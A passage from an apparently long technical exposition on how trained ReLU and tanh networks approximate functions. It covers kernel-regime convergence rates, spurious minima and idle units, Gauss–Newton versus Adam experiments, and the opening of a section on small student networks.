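| 3/4 | 0.090 | 51 |
| 5/4 | 0.032 | 140 |
| 21/4 | 0.0018 | 2,500 |
| 201/4 | 0.00002 | 230,000 |

The times grow without limit as the waves get faster.

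### From smoothness to a speed

Suppose first that the kernel never changes. Write the error as a sum of these waves, with coefficient cₖ at frequency ωₖ, so that E is the sum of the cₖ². The argument uses two other sums as well:

- F, the sum of cₖ²/ωₖ², in which fast waves count for little;
- G, the sum of ωₖ^(2s)·cₖ², in which they count for more. A target of smoothness s is one with finite G.

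1. The error equation gives dE/dt = −F. This alone doesn't show that E becomes small. An error of size 1 in a wave of frequency 100 has E = 1 but F = 0.0001, so it hardly moves.
2. Every coefficient shrinks, so G never rises above its starting value G₀.
3. The interpolation inequality links the three sums: E ≤ F^(s/(s+1)) · G^(1/(s+1)). For a single wave the two sides are equal, because the powers of ω cancel. Rearranged, it reads F ≥ E^(1+1/s)/G^(1/s). If G is bounded, a large E forces F to be large too.
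4. Together, dE/dt ≤ −E^(1+1/s)/G₀^(1/s), and solving this gives E ≤ G₀·(s/t)^s.

Here s can be any positive number, and the decay is a power of time instead of an exponential. For s = 1/2, E falls at least as fast as 1/√t, so each halving of the error √E may take 15 times as long as all the training before it.

### The floor set by the width

At the start, the kernel of a network with m units differs slightly from the infinite-width kernel because it is an average over m random kinks. It also changes as the kinks move. Gentile and Welper show that this change is at most of order h^(1−s) if no kink moves further than h, and they choose h large enough for the bound to cover the initial random difference as well.

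When a kink moves, its unit's derivative changes only between the old position and the new one. These short intervals are spread over the domain and mostly don't overlap, so the m changes add up like perpendicular vectors, and their sum is much smaller than if they all pointed the same way. This gives the exponent 1 − s, whereas adding up the sizes of the changes one by one gives only h^(1/2−s), and the final rate could then never exceed about 0.013.

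The proof also requires s to be below 1/2. The derivative of the output with respect to a kink's position is a step function, whose coefficients fall like 1/ω, so its G is finite only if s is below 1/2. For larger s, moving a single kink could make G infinite, which would break step 2. The theorem still applies to smoother targets, but the extra smoothness doesn't improve its guarantee.

With constants left out, the departures add a term to the inequality in step 4:

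dE/dt ≤ −E^(1+1/s)/G₀^(1/s) + h^(1−s)·E.

The first term wins as long as E is above G₀·h^(s(1−s)). Below that floor, the proof can't rule out that the disturbance cancels all further progress. (E can't rise again, because gradient flow never increases the loss.)

The last step is to find h. Each kink moves at a speed of at most √(2E/m). Above the floor, √E decays exponentially at a rate of about h^(1−s), so no kink travels further than about 1/(√m · h^(1−s)). Setting this distance equal to h gives h = m^(−1/(2(2−s))). This reasoning is circular, because the decay itself assumes that no kink moves further than h, but the argument that resolves the same circularity in the finite-sample proof also works here.

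Putting h into the floor gives the main result. With high probability over the random start, and after enough training,

√E ≤ constant × m^(−p) × √G₀, with p = s(1 − s)/(4(2 − s)).

The floor can also be expressed as a limit on frequency. The decay exceeds the disturbance only for waves whose eigenvalue is above about h^(1−s), which are those with frequency below about m^((1−s)/(4(2−s))). As s approaches 1/2, this limit becomes m^(1/12). The proof therefore needs about K¹² units to guarantee that the network learns the first K waves. For ten waves that is 10¹² units, although a few dozen well-chosen straight pieces would be enough.

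### What the guarantee costs in units

Gentile and Welper compare their rate with s, the rate of a bent line with evenly spaced kinks and free slopes. The last two columns show how many times more units it takes to halve the error bound.

| Smoothness s | Rate after training | Evenly spaced kinks | Units, trained | Units, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1,024 |
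| 0.25 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0.038 | 0.4 | 10⁸ | 5.7 |
| 0.5 (the limit) | 1/24 | 1/2 | 17 million | 4 |

The rate for evenly spaced kinks is 8 to 12 times the trained rate throughout. Removing the restriction on s would barely help, because the formula for p peaks at 0.043, near s = 0.59.

Gentile and Welper attribute part of the loss to the frozen signs of the outgoing weights. Each unit can change the slope only by ±1/√m. With 10,000 units that is 0.01, so a kink where the slope changes by 1 needs 100 units at the same point. Training the outgoing weights wouldn't fully solve this, because in the kernel regime they stay close to ±1 too.

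They offer this as a motivation and prove no lower bound, but a target that jumps from 0 to 1 gives one. Its smoothness is just below 1/2, so evenly spaced kinks approximate it at a rate just below 1/2. In the frozen-sign network, about half the units have a positive sign, so the slope never exceeds about √m/2. A function whose slope is at most A misses the jump by at least 1/(12A) in integrated squared error. The error √E is therefore at least about 0.4·m^(−1/4) wherever the kinks are placed, which limits the rate to 1/4, about half that of evenly spaced kinks, regardless of training.

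Keeping the kinks near their starting points is a bigger limitation. As s approaches 1/2, the theorem limits their movement to order m^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for 1,000 units if the constant is 1. About 100 kinks start within 0.1 of the jump. Only about half can steepen the network there, namely positive units that cross the jump from the right and negative units that cross it from the left. Each crossing adds 0.032 to the slope, so the slope at the jump can rise by only about 1.6. For general m it can rise by about m^(1/6)/2, so the error can't fall faster than m^(−1/12). The proved exponent is 1/24, so a sharper analysis could at most double it while keeping the kinks this close to their starting points.

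In exchange, the result holds near almost every random start. An ordinary approximation theorem guarantees only that a good setting of the weights exists somewhere. Gentile and Welper's corollary puts one within about m^(−1/3) of wherever the kinks begin, so gradient flow doesn't have to move far to reach it. This takes far more units than the target needs, and Gentile and Welper see that surplus as another form of over-parametrisation. The number of spare units needed grows as the error shrinks, which lowers the rate.

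### What the trained networks did

Because the theorem relies on a nearly constant kernel, Gentile and Welper also trained networks on three targets: a Gaussian bump about 0.5 high with standard deviation 0.2, the cusp 1 − √|x|, and a jump from 0 to 1 at x = 0. They used eight widths from 18 to 1,000, with 100 random starts for each setting, and repeated each experiment with the outgoing weights trained too. They trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, until the error stopped improving noticeably.

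The table shows the measured order, the exponent p with which the error was falling at a given width. The averages are over all eight widths.

| Target | Outgoing weights | m = 18 | m = 100 | m = 316 | m = 1,000 | Average | Evenly spaced kinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | frozen | 0.62 | 1.94 | 5.16 | 0.93 | 1.90 | 2 |
| Gaussian | trained | 2.76 | 1.27 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 2 |
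| Cusp | frozen | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.53 | below 1 |
| Cusp | trained | 1.98 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.50 | below 1 |
| Jump | frozen | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | below 1/2 |
| Jump | trained | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | below 1/2 |

Gentile and Welper conclude that the orders lie between their theoretical 1/24 and those of evenly spaced kinks, and that they improve with the smoothness of the target. This is true of the averages but not at every width. With frozen outgoing weights, the Gaussian's order was above 2 at widths 178 and 316. With trained outgoing weights, the jump's order was below 1/24 from width 178 on. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only frozen outgoing weights and bounds the size of the error, not its local slope. With trained outgoing weights, the orders for the Gaussian and the jump were also still dropping at the largest width,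 so the experiments don't show where they level off.

Training used 2m samples rather than the whole interval. With frozen outgoing weights, the network has only m trainable numbers, so it is under-parametrised in both senses. When both layers train, it has 2m. By the usual count, these runs lie exactly on the border between the two regimes, and some of their error may be estimation error. Too few samples can't explain the frozen network's result on the jump, because the samples, if evenly spread, locate the jump to within about 1/m, which would allow an order of 1/2.

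In every case, the kinks eventually left the neighbourhood that the proof uses. The largest distance any kink moved did shrink with width, at average orders of 0.36 for the Gaussian, 0.31 for the cusp and 0.23 for the jump, which is fairly close to the predicted 1/3. At width 100, the final positions showed some adaptation to the target, which can't happen in the kernel regime. This may be why the frozen network's order on the jump, 0.14, is above the 1/12 available to kinks that stay near their starting positions, though it is still well below the 1/4 that the frozen signs allow. On the jump, no weight grew beyond 5. The trained networks stacked many small steps, whereas a hand-built network would make a steep ramp from two units with very large outgoing weights.

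The experiments support the claim that trained networks lose rate, but they don't support the kernel argument's explanation of how much, because by the end of training the networks had left the range where that argument applies.

### Several inputs and more layers

The proof for one input relies on explicit eigenfunctions. It also relies on the derivative with respect to one kink not depending on the other kinks, which makes the starting kernel an average of independent terms. In a deep network, each derivative depends on the weights in other layers. Welper (2023), in *Approximation Results for Gradient Descent trained Neural Networks*, handles this dependence layer by layer, for networks of fixed depth whose d inputs form a point on the unit sphere. The first matrix and the final ±1 signs stay fixed, and gradient flow trains everything between them. But the proof uses only the training of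 the second-to-last layer to show that the error falls, and treats changes in the other layers as disturbances. The abstract of the journal version, *Approximation Results for Gradient Flow Trained Neural Networks* (Welper, 2024), mentions only the training of that layer.

To obtain the inequality without the explicit sine waves, Welper assumes that the kernel is coercive, meaning that its eigenvalue for waves of frequency k is at least a constant times k^(−2β) for some β. In the one-input network, β is 1. For ReLU networks with biases, known results on the full kernel (all layers included) give β = d/2. But Welper's proof needs an activation with four well-behaved derivatives, which excludes ReLU.

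Welper tested coercivity for smoother activations only numerically, with 100 points, two input dimensions and a hidden layer of width 1,000. The eigenvalues for ReLU and for ELU (which replaces ReLU's flat half with an exponential curve) fell like a power of the frequency, as coercivity requires. Those for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, seemed to fall faster than any power. Of the three, only GELU is smooth enough for the theorem (ELU's second derivative jumps at zero), but it appears to violate the coercivity assumption. An activation that meets both conditions would presumably need a jump in some derivative beyond the fourth. Welper calls the results preliminary because most of the eigenvalues were smaller than the difference between the kernels of two randomly initialised networks, and the smallest were at the limit of the computer's precision.

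If we take β = d/2 anyway and let the smoothness approach its limit of 1/2, Welper's rate approaches 1/(12d − 8). The table compares it with 1/(2d), the rate he expects from classical methods.

| Inputs d | Rate after training | Classical rate | Width to halve the bound | Classical equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/28 | 1/6 | 3 × 10⁸ times more | 64 times more |
| 10 | 1/112 | 1/20 | 5 × 10³³ times more | 10⁶ times more |

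Smoother activations have a larger β and would do worse. The table also makes the deep network look better than it should, because m is the network's width, and a layer between two groups of m units has about m² weights. In terms of the number of weights, the exponents after training are half as large. Welper stresses that these are only upper bounds on the error, and that real networks may do better.

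### Steps of finite size

The later paper by Welper replaces gradient flow, which is an idealisation, with ordinary gradient descent, still on the population loss. The rate for one input stays the same. For deep networks, Welper now trains only the second-to-last layer, and the best rate becomes 1/(12d), again with β = d/2. As long as the error is above the floor, each step of size η shrinks E by at least a factor exp(−η·h^(1−s)), up to a constant.

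The theorem allows η to be as large as a multiple of h√m, which grows like m^(1/6) when s is near 1/2. Welper explains that the factor 1/√m in the network makes the gradients small. But this condition can't be sufficient for very wide networks. Each step multiplies the coefficient of the slowest wave by about 1 − 0.81η, so that part of the error grows once η is above about 2.5. The gap in the proof is that the mean value theorem requires the error at some point part-way through the step, but the proof uses the error at the start. For η below about 1.2, the difference only slows the decay, so the proof should still work with a fixed step size. Reaching the floor then takes about m^(1/6)·log m steps for s near 1/2, ignoring constants.

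### Adding the samples back

These results bound the approximation and optimisation errors together, but they assume that training has access to the whole target. *Approximation, Estimation and Optimization Errors for a Deep Neural Network* (Welper and Keene, 2025) also bounds the estimation error, again for the second-to-last layer of a deep network on the sphere. Its result for the ordinary squared loss holds in the under-parametrised regime, and a second result, which uses a kernel-based loss, holds in both the under- and over-parametrised regimes. This addresses the conflict between classical bounds on estimation error, which require more samples than weights, and the training proofs, which require more weights than samples.

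The earlier paper *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks (2022)* proves that networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations learn each eigenfunction (wave) of the infinite-width kernel at about the speed its eigenvalue sets. The theorem concerns the population loss, with both layers and the biases trained. It requires less width and fewer samples for eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues. This fits the picture of a floor, in which a network of modest width reliably learns the low-frequency waves but the proof doesn't cover the high-frequency ones.

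The kernel itself does not cause the low rates. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), gradient flow with a fixed kernel of Sobolev type, which corresponds to infinite width, learns smooth targets from samples at the best possible rate. In *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, Kohler (2025) obtains a near-optimal rate for an over-parametrised deep network in which gradient descent trains all the weights.

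Showing that a finite network stays close to its kernel limit requires a very large width, in over-parametrised theory too. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* (2023) uses a bound on the largest difference between the trained network and its kernel limit, over all training times and all inputs in a fixed ball. For a network of width m, the bound is m^(−1/24) up to a logarithmic factor, by coincidence the same exponent as Gentile and Welper's. For the bound to guarantee a difference smaller than 1/n with n samples, the width has to be more than n²⁴, or 10⁴⁸ units for 100 samples.

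Networks with random hidden units can still reach the full approximation rate. *Optimal Sobolev Approximation by Deterministic and Random Shallow Sigmoidal Networks* (2026) proves this for Sobolev targets and smooth sigmoid activations, with hidden units drawn independently and more of them by a logarithmic factor. Its experiments cover up to ten input dimensions and targets with up to 20 derivatives. Unlike in Gentile and Welper's setting, the outgoing weights can take whatever values the target needs, and the random incoming weights must be on a scale that the theorem prescribes for each number of units. Because the hidden units stay fixed, finding the outgoing weights is a convex problem.

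Comparing the network with the mean-field limit instead avoids the requirement that units stay near where they started. Glasgow and Bruna bound the squared gap between the network and this limit by m^(−c/6), which is m^(−1/2) if the infinite network's loss falls like t^(−3). The squared error in Gentile and Welper's theorem falls at best like m^(−1/12). These rates aren't directly comparable, because Glasgow and Bruna assume how fast the infinite network learns, while Gentile and Welper prove their error bound from the smoothness of the target. Smoothness also matters to Glasgow and Bruna's result. They trained both layers up to time 512 on targets of varying smoothness that depend on one direction. With two inputs, the smoother targets met their theorem's condition on the loss, and the least smooth one didn't.

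## Where training of small networks gets stuck, and what does better

The theorems about trained networks give only upper bounds on the error, so the actual error could be much smaller. Measuring it requires experiments on target functions whose values are known everywhere. Adcock and Dexter (2020) ran an early, broad set of such experiments in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation* and compared the networks with one of the best classical methods for smooth functions.

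### Four correct digits

Adcock and Dexter trained fully connected ReLU networks with up to 20 hidden layers and up to 800 units per layer. They trained most of them on no more than about 1,000 random, noise-free samples of a target with one to eight inputs, and used 20 different sets of samples in each experiment. After comparing several training algorithms, they chose Adam with a decreasing step size. They measured the root-mean-square error on up to 1.9 million test points and divided it by the root-mean-square size of the target.

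The classical method, compressed sensing, writes the target as a combination of about 3,000 polynomials. A thousand samples can't determine 3,000 coefficients, but a smooth target has only a few large ones. So the method picks the coefficients with the smallest weighted sum of absolute values among those that nearly match the samples.

| Target | Inputs | Compressed sensing | Best trained networks |
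|---|---|---|---|
| Very smooth: exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64) | 8 | nearly 8 correct digits | 3 correct digits |
| Less smooth, some inputs matter more than others | 8 | error about 0.02 | error about 0.004 |
| Jump from 0 to 1 along a diagonal | 2 and 4 | doesn't converge | at most 2 correct digits |

The networks rarely got beyond four correct digits on any smooth target, while compressed sensing reliably reached six or seven. The networks' result in the first row is weaker than it looks, because that target only varies between 0.88 and 0.94. The best constant already has an error of 0.6%, and training improved on that by about one digit. Compressed sensing had some help, because Adcock and Dexter set its tolerance using the target's true coefficients, which a user wouldn't know. It was also less flexible than the networks, as the other two rows show.

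Part of the limit on accuracy comes from the stopping rule. In single precision, training stopped at a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is a typical error of 0.0007, or about three digits. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision improved some networks but made a 20-layer one worse, and four digits remained the usual limit. Estimation error also contributes. One network with 20 layers of 200 units fitted its samples to the required tolerance but still had a spike between them. In the first row of the table, the best networks had between 1,000 and 100,000 weights, so they were under-parametrised relative to the target but mostly not relative to the samples.

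Some weights approximate the jump well, but training doesn't find them. A steep ramp can imitate the jump, but in the construction that Adcock and Dexter cite, an error of 0.01 takes a weight of about 10,000. Their networks started with weights near zero, and the step sizes in a single-precision run add up to only about 6.6 if each pass through the data is one step. Adam changes a weight by roughly the step size at each step, so no weight could change by much more than that in total. A deep network can also build a steep ramp by multiplying moderate slopes, but the trained networks didn't do this well enough to get more than two correct digits.

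Adcock and Dexter also proved that a network designed for the purpose can match compressed sensing. Its hidden layers have fixed weights that approximate the polynomials, and training adjusts only the output weights. Training minimises the square root of the training loss plus a weighted sum of the sizes of the output weights, which is a convex problem and almost the same one that compressed sensing solves. For targets with convergent power series, the error falls like exp(−γs^(1/d)), where d is the number of inputs, γ depends on the target, and s, the number of polynomials, can grow with the number of samples n like √n, up to logarithms. With eight inputs, doubling the exponent takes about 65,000 times as many samples. Adcock and Dexter don't expect this network to do better than compressed sensing, and it would do equally badly on targets with jumps.

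### Kinks that never reach a sample

A network with one input and one hidden layer can train poorly because of its starting weights and biases. Kaiming He and colleagues' popular method draws the weights at random, and the usual software defaults set the biases to zero. Every hidden unit's kink is then at 0, so the network starts as two straight lines that meet there. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (Holzmüller and Steinwart, 2020) proves that for many data sets the network keeps this shape during training.

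In one illustration, 300 samples lie on both sides of 0, none within 0.5 of it, and the targets curve on each side. A network of 16 units could follow the targets closely with a few kinks on each side. But during training all 16 kinks stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, where there were no samples, so the network fitted one straight line to the left-hand samples and another to the right-hand ones.

Six samples are enough to produce the same failure:

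| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

A bent line with kinks at −2, −1, 1 and 2 passes through all six points, and six units can produce it. The best straight line on each side is y = 0, which leaves a training loss of 2. If the network fits that line on both sides and all its kinks lie strictly between −1 and 1, a small change in the weights can only tilt or shift the two lines, which can't lower the loss. The network is therefore at a spurious minimum, meaning a local minimum whose loss is above the lowest possible, which here is zero.

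The kinks stay in place because the slopes of the two lines adjust much faster than anything else. On the right-hand side, the slope is the sum of aᵣwᵣ and the intercept is b₀ plus the sum of aᵣbᵣ, with both sums taken over the units with positive wᵣ.

1. Under gradient flow, the speed at which each quantity adjusts is proportional to the sum of its squared derivatives with respect to the weights. For the slope this is the sum of wᵣ² + aᵣ², which is about m with He's recipe. For the intercept it is 1 plus the sum of aᵣ², or about 2. With 1,000 units, the slopes adjust about 500 times as fast as the intercepts.
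2. If the best lines pass through the origin, the intercepts are right from the start. Only the slopes need to change, which takes a time of order 1/m.
3. During that time, each bias moves at a speed proportional to its outgoing weight, which is of order 1/√m. It therefore covers a distance of order m^(−3/2).
4. The kink is at −bᵣ/wᵣ, so it can reach a sample only if wᵣ started within about m^(−3/2) of zero. The chance that any of the m units did so is of order m^(−1/2).

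A wider network is therefore more likely to get stuck. The proof by Du and colleagues that wide networks reach zero training loss doesn't apply here, because it requires that no two inputs lie on the same line through the origin, and one-dimensional inputs all do.

Holzmüller and Steinwart also let the width grow with the number of samples, but more slowly, so that the networks are under-parametrised relative to the samples. The approximation error then goes to zero, but the population loss doesn't approach its lowest possible value, no matter when training stops. The failure is entirely optimisation error. The failure also occurs with many inputs if the data lie on a line through the origin.

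The theorem requires that few or no inputs lie near 0 and that the best line on each side pass through the origin. Ordinary data may not meet these conditions. When Holzmüller and Steinwart shifted all the outputs up by a constant, the chance of a kink crossing a sample behaved differently once the width m was much larger than the inverse of the shift. When the conditions were met, the chance fell roughly like 1/√m, even for small networks, in 10,000 simulations per setting on the six points above. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few samples per step, behaved similarly when they stopped it early. They saw a milder version of the effect with two inputs, using 33 points on 11 rays from the origin and widths from 128 to 8,192.

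To avoid this, Steinwart had suggested placing the kinks at random between the samples, and random starting biases also spread them out. A wide enough network then starts with kinks in the right places to fit the samples without moving any. Holzmüller and Steinwart leave open whether such a network predicts well between the samples, and whether kinks move to useful places in a network of moderate width. Gentile and Welper trained networks whose kinks started at random positions. These networks adapted somewhat to the target but still lost much of the approximation rate.

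### Units that never switch on

Random biases can also make a ReLU unit's weighted sum negative at every input, so the unit outputs zero everywhere. Small changes to its weights don't change the output, so its gradient is zero and training never updates it.

With one input between −1 and 1 and normally distributed weights and biases of equal spread, a ReLU unit starts idle, with zero output for every input, if its bias is below −|w|, where w is its weight. This happens a quarter of the time. In a network of 50 units, the chance that fewer than three are idle is below one in 10,000. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) uses this to prove that training almost never finds the best weights of a wide network that is under-parametrised relative to its samples.

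The argument applies when at least three units in the first hidden layer are idle. If the lowest possible training loss is above zero, the output is wrong on at least one sample even with the best weights. Three ReLU units can form a narrow tent around that sample that is zero at all the others, which lowers the loss. So a network with three idle units always has a higher loss than the best network of the same size. Since idle units stay idle, training can't close the gap. The probability that training misses the lowest loss approaches 1 at least exponentially fast as the first layer gets wider, and also as the network gets deeper. The theorem covers deep networks, any step sizes and most common algorithms, including Adam and momentum methods.

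The gap may be tiny, however. When a network with one hidden layer of m units fits x², the lowest population loss falls roughly like 1/m⁴. If three of 100 units are idle, this loss rises by about 13%, and if a quarter are idle, it roughly triples. A fixed fraction of idle units therefore changes the constant but not the approximation rate. Do and colleagues stress that training may well succeed in practice, but that it would have to do so by converging to a loss close enough to the lowest one, not to the lowest loss itself.

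Units are less likely to start out idle when a network has more inputs. If the inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube from −1 to 1, fewer than one in 70,000 units starts out idle on the whole cube, because the bias has to outweigh all ten incoming weights combined. Samples don't fill the cube, so more units than this will be off at every sample, but idle units are still much more common with few inputs.

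In a narrow, deep network, every unit in one layer can be off, which makes the output constant. O'Dowd (2026), in *Learning Without Training*, gives the example of a network that should learn |t| but outputs a constant after a poor start, even though two ReLU units can represent |t| exactly. Researchers call this "dead on arrival". Adcock and Dexter also found that training failed immediately for networks that were too shallow and narrow. They chose the spread of their starting weights to make failures rare.

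### Adding one unit at a time

Training can miss the best weights even when it starts from better ones. Holzmüller and Steinwart cite experiments by Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir on certain ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In these experiments, gradient descent could become more likely to end in a spurious minimum as the number of units and samples increased.

No other fast algorithm can be reliable on every problem either, unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1989 that finding the best weights of some small networks is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Digvijay Boob and colleagues proved similar results for certain ReLU networks in 2018.

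Finding the best weights for a small network is difficult because its units can divide the samples in so many ways. Once we fix which samples each unit is switched on for, and the sign of its outgoing weight, the problem is convex. But with d inputs, each unit can divide n samples in up to about n^d ways, so m units give up to about n^(dm) combinations. For 300 samples, ten inputs and 16 units, that is about 10³⁹⁶.

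Holzmüller and Steinwart point out that, because of this hardness, statistical guarantees that assume zero optimisation error may apply only to computationally infeasible algorithms. However, an algorithm could predict well without finding the lowest loss.

The greedy algorithm that reaches Barron's rate adds one unit at a time and then readjusts the outgoing weights by least squares, so it avoids searching over all units at once. To prove that it reaches this rate, suppose the target f is an average of units, some with a minus sign, each with a root-mean-square size of at most 1. Let e be the remaining error after k units and E its mean square.

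1. The least-squares step makes e uncorrelated with the current output, so the average of e·f equals the average of e², which is E.
2. Since f is an average of units, at least one unit g must have an average of e·g that is E or more.
3. Adding g with the best outgoing weight lowers the mean squared error by at least E².
4. So 1/E increases by at least 1 with every unit, and after m units E is at most 1/(m + 1).

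With 100 units, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1, in any dimension. The proof doesn't depend on gradient descent or a good starting point. If the method compares units scaled to equal size, then on the six samples above it first picks a unit that is on at only one of the outermost samples, which lowers the training loss from 2 to 11/6. Each new unit corrects some error that the earlier ones can't, so the method fits all six samples exactly after at most six units.

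The hard part is finding the unit in step 2. With one input, we can scan all the kink positions, but with d inputs, a grid of directions spaced 0.1 apart has on the order of 10^d points, and a search by gradient descent can get stuck. The guarantee still holds with four times as many units, as long as every search finds a unit with at least half the best possible correlation.

Fixing the directions in advance avoids having to search for them, but the proved rate is slower. O'Dowd compares two results for the same class of functions on a d-dimensional sphere, averages of terms |x·y| over directions y. If the directions may depend on the target, an existence proof gives the rate (d + 3)/(2d), the same exponent that Siegel and Xu found for ReLU units. If the directions are fixed and spread evenly enough, explicit formulas give the outgoing weights from the samples without training, but the proved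 rate is only 2/d. For d = 10, halving the error bound takes about 2.9 times as many units in the first case and 32 times as many in the second. O'Dowd concludes that existence results can be a misleading reason for choosing a model.

### Removing the slow directions

Gradient descent can also be slow without being stuck, as it is for fast waves in the kernel regime. Gauss–Newton training removes the difference in speed between the components of the error. Let J be the matrix with one row per sample and one column per weight, whose entries are the derivatives of the outputs. If we change the weights by a small amount δ, the outputs change by about Jδ. The Gauss–Newton step chooses the δ for which Jδ comes closest to cancelling the error e:

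δ = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀe.

In the earlier one-weight example, f(x) = wx with a correct output of 1 at both x = 1 and x = 2, J has the entries 1 and 2. At w = 0, both errors are −1, so δ = 3/5, and one step reaches the best weight.

Gradient flow changes the errors e at the rate −JJᵀe, where JJᵀ is the matrix H of the kernel proof. Gauss–Newton flow changes them at the rate −Pe, where P keeps the part of the error that small weight changes can reduce and removes the rest. The eigenvalues of P are all 0 or 1, so at any moment every reducible component shrinks at the same relative speed. If P stays constant, each component falls to 1% of its initial size after a time of 4.6. Gradient flow took a time between 37 and 4,400 to reach 1% for the waves around a circle in the kernel regime.

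The kernel proof needs JJᵀ to be invertible, which requires at least as many weights as samples. The Gauss–Newton formula inverts JᵀJ instead, which is possible only with at most as many weights as samples, so it suits networks that are under-parametrised relative to the samples. JᵀJ is also a manageable size for small networks, with about 150,000 entries for 385 weights compared with 10¹⁸ for a billion.

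Some weights in a ReLU network are redundant, so JᵀJ is never invertible. A common fix, due to Kenneth Levenberg and Donald Marquardt, is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to JᵀJ. Networks with smooth activations such as tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, don't have this redundancy.

Other methods derive the same kind of correction differently or estimate it with less computation. Natural-gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1998, measures a step by how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities. For squared error with normally distributed noise of fixed size, it uses JᵀJ up to a constant factor. The quasi-Newton method L-BFGS estimates the curvature from its most recent steps, without computing J.

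Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, prove that a Gauss–Newton-type method converges exponentially at a fixed width. They split training into stages. Each stage minimises the loss plus a penalty for moving the output far from its value at the start of the stage, so it only needs to find a nearby solution. The proof requires a smooth activation, derivatives that stay independent of each other along the whole path, and a network able to approximate the exact solution of each stage. To prove that the weights also converge, they further require a start close enough to the target.

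These conditions exclude bad starting points but don't provide a way out of them. At a spurious minimum where the gradient Jᵀe is zero, the Gauss–Newton step δ is also zero, so Gauss–Newton training stops there too.

### Accuracy with a few hundred weights

Zheng and colleagues compared seven optimisers on small tanh networks with one hidden layer, using each one to solve the individual stages. With their settings, the goal of each stage is to move the output one eleventh of the way towards the correct values. The first network has ten units and 31 weights and learns x² between −10 and 10 from 256 samples. The second has 32 units and 385 weights and learns cos(πx₁) + … + cos(πx₁₀) from 1,000 samples. The third has 321 weights and learns to predict Californian house prices from eight features, using 1,000 of the available records. All three networks have fewer weights than samples.

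The table gives the root-mean-square error on 1,000 test inputs, as a percentage of the root-mean-square size of the target.

| Optimiser | x², 31 weights | Ten cosines, 385 weights | House prices, 321 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton | 0.055 | 2.9 | 70 |
| L-BFGS | 0.15 | 2.4 | 64 |
| Adam | 1.1 | 9.0 | 61 |
| AdamW | 1.6 | 5.7 | 62 |
| Muon | 2.2 | 3.5 | 65 |
| SOAP | 2.8 | 2.0 | 60 |
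| Shampoo | 4.0 | 5.1 | 66 |

For x², the errors of the best and worst optimisers differ by a factor of more than 70, and nearly all of the error is optimisation error. Two tanh units with the same bias and small, opposite incoming weights, plus a constant, can approximate x² as closely as we like. With incoming weights of ±0.001 and outgoing weights of about 1.3 million, the error is around 0.0025%, one twentieth of the best result in the table. No optimiser reached an error this low, even with ten units.

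Gauss–Newton and L-BFGS were also the fastest on this problem, taking 12 and 7 seconds on a laptop, against 21 for Adam. Gauss–Newton kept the smallest singular value of J, which measures how close the weights are to being redundant, near 0.01. With the other optimisers it fell to about 10⁻¹⁴, so their networks had almost redundant weights.

On the ten cosines, the ranking changed and the gaps shrank. SOAP, which rescales the gradient of each weight matrix using statistics of past gradients, had the lowest error, followed by L-BFGS and Gauss–Newton. Part of the remaining error is estimation error, since the Gauss–Newton network's error was about 1.7% on its training samples and 2.9% on new inputs. Zheng and colleagues also trained a network with 128 units and 1,537 weights, which is more weights than samples. With this larger network, Adam's error fell from 9.0% to 6.9%, but L-BFGS's rose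 from 2.4% to 2.9% and Gauss–Newton's from 2.9% to 3.3%.

These numbers come from running the optimisers within a particular scheme, with 500 steps per stage for Adam and its relatives, so they don't show what Adam would reach on its own with careful tuning. They also cover only networks with a single hidden layer.

On the house prices, the choice of optimiser made little difference. All seven networks had training errors of about 30% and test errors of 60% to 70%. L-BFGS reached the lowest training loss but only the fourth-best test error, and Gauss–Newton had the highest test error despite a lower training loss than Adam. With 1,000 noisy records and 321 weights, most of the error comes from the data, which a better optimiser can't fix.

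## What a network smaller than its target learns

We don't know the true relation between features and price for Californian houses, so we can't say which function the best 321-weight network computes. When the target is itself a network, we can often work out the best network's function. Suppose the target has one hidden layer of k units and the student has m < k units. The student is then under-parametrised relative to the target, however many samples it trains on.

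In most of this work, the d inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target's incoming weights v₁, …, vₖ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. For such inputs, the Hermite expansion splits an activation into constant, linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts that are uncorrelated with one another. The relative sizes of these parts largely determine what a small student can learn.

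### One unit in place of many

Şimşek and colleagues study the target σ(v₁·x) + … + σ(vₖ·x), where σ is the error function erf, rescaled to closely resemble tanh. The best student with a single unit, aσ(w·x), has outgoing weight a = k and a w that points in the direction of v₁ + … + vₖ with length 1/√(2k − 1). This w is the average of the target's incoming weights, scaled down from length 1/√k. For k = 4, the length drops from 0.5 to 0.38.

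The proof shows that w must weight all target units equally at any stationary point, except the trivial ones where w = 0 or a = 0.

1. The loss depends on w only through its length and its cosines u₁, …, uₖ with the target directions. The squares of these cosines add up to at most 1.
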